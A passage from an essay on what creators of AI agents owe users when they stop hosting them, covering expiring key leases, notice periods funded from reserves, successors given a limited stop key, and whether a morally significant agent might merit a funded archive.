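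A lease avoids most of the trouble over proving a death because it requires regular proof that the creator is alive. If the biologist doesn't renew the bulletin agent's keys, they expire within 30 days, whether the biologist has died, lost interest or gone into hospital. Nobody gains control when the keys expire, so a thief would gain nothing by falsely reporting the biologist's death. If the biologist recovers, the bulletin will have missed a few issues. A lease doesn't prevent someone from faking a renewal, but a librarian who knows the biologist would be hard to fool for long.

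### How long the duty lasts

A creator that stops hosting an agent can reasonably be expected to give people enough time and help to manage without it. This duty grows with the reliance the creator has encouraged, so someone who advertises a companion for life owes its users more than someone who offers a bulletin as an experiment. The duty does not extend to hosting the agent forever, because no creator can guarantee that. A duty of perpetual hosting would outlast the people and companies that owed it, and would discourage them from offering useful services.

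The notice period should depend on how long the people who rely on the agent need to replace it. Subscribers might need a month, and the charity might need six. Even for the agent that controls the oxygen in the seagrass tanks, the creator's duty ends once a replacement is working.

A creator can pay for the notice period from a reserve. Suppose the 30 paying readers each pay $24 in January, and the biologist immediately announces that the bulletin will close on June 30. Six months of operation cost 6 × $50 = $300, and refunds for the other half of the year cost 30 × $12 = $360. The plan works only if at least $660 of the $720 that the readers paid is still in the account.

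At Character.AI's rate of losses, six months' notice would have cost $48 million to $54 million, more than the $44.7 million in cash the two sales would raise. A company has to set aside money for an orderly closure while it can still save, in a form that its other creditors can't claim.

A creator can give less notice, or none, if a named successor has agreed to the role and has working access. The biologist could give a librarian a separate key to stop the agent, write to subscribers and download the archive, but not to spend money or edit issues. They could test the key once a year. If the librarian changed jobs, the biologist would have to find someone else before renewing the agent's lease.

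If a future agent mattered morally, its creator might also owe it a funded archive, because six months' notice would help everyone except the agent. Keeping the agent running would cost more, but several people could share the cost. One of Hu and Long's participants imagined grandchildren sending cryptocurrency as an offering to an ancestor's agent, which would spend it on upkeep and last as long as someone in the family was willing to keep paying.
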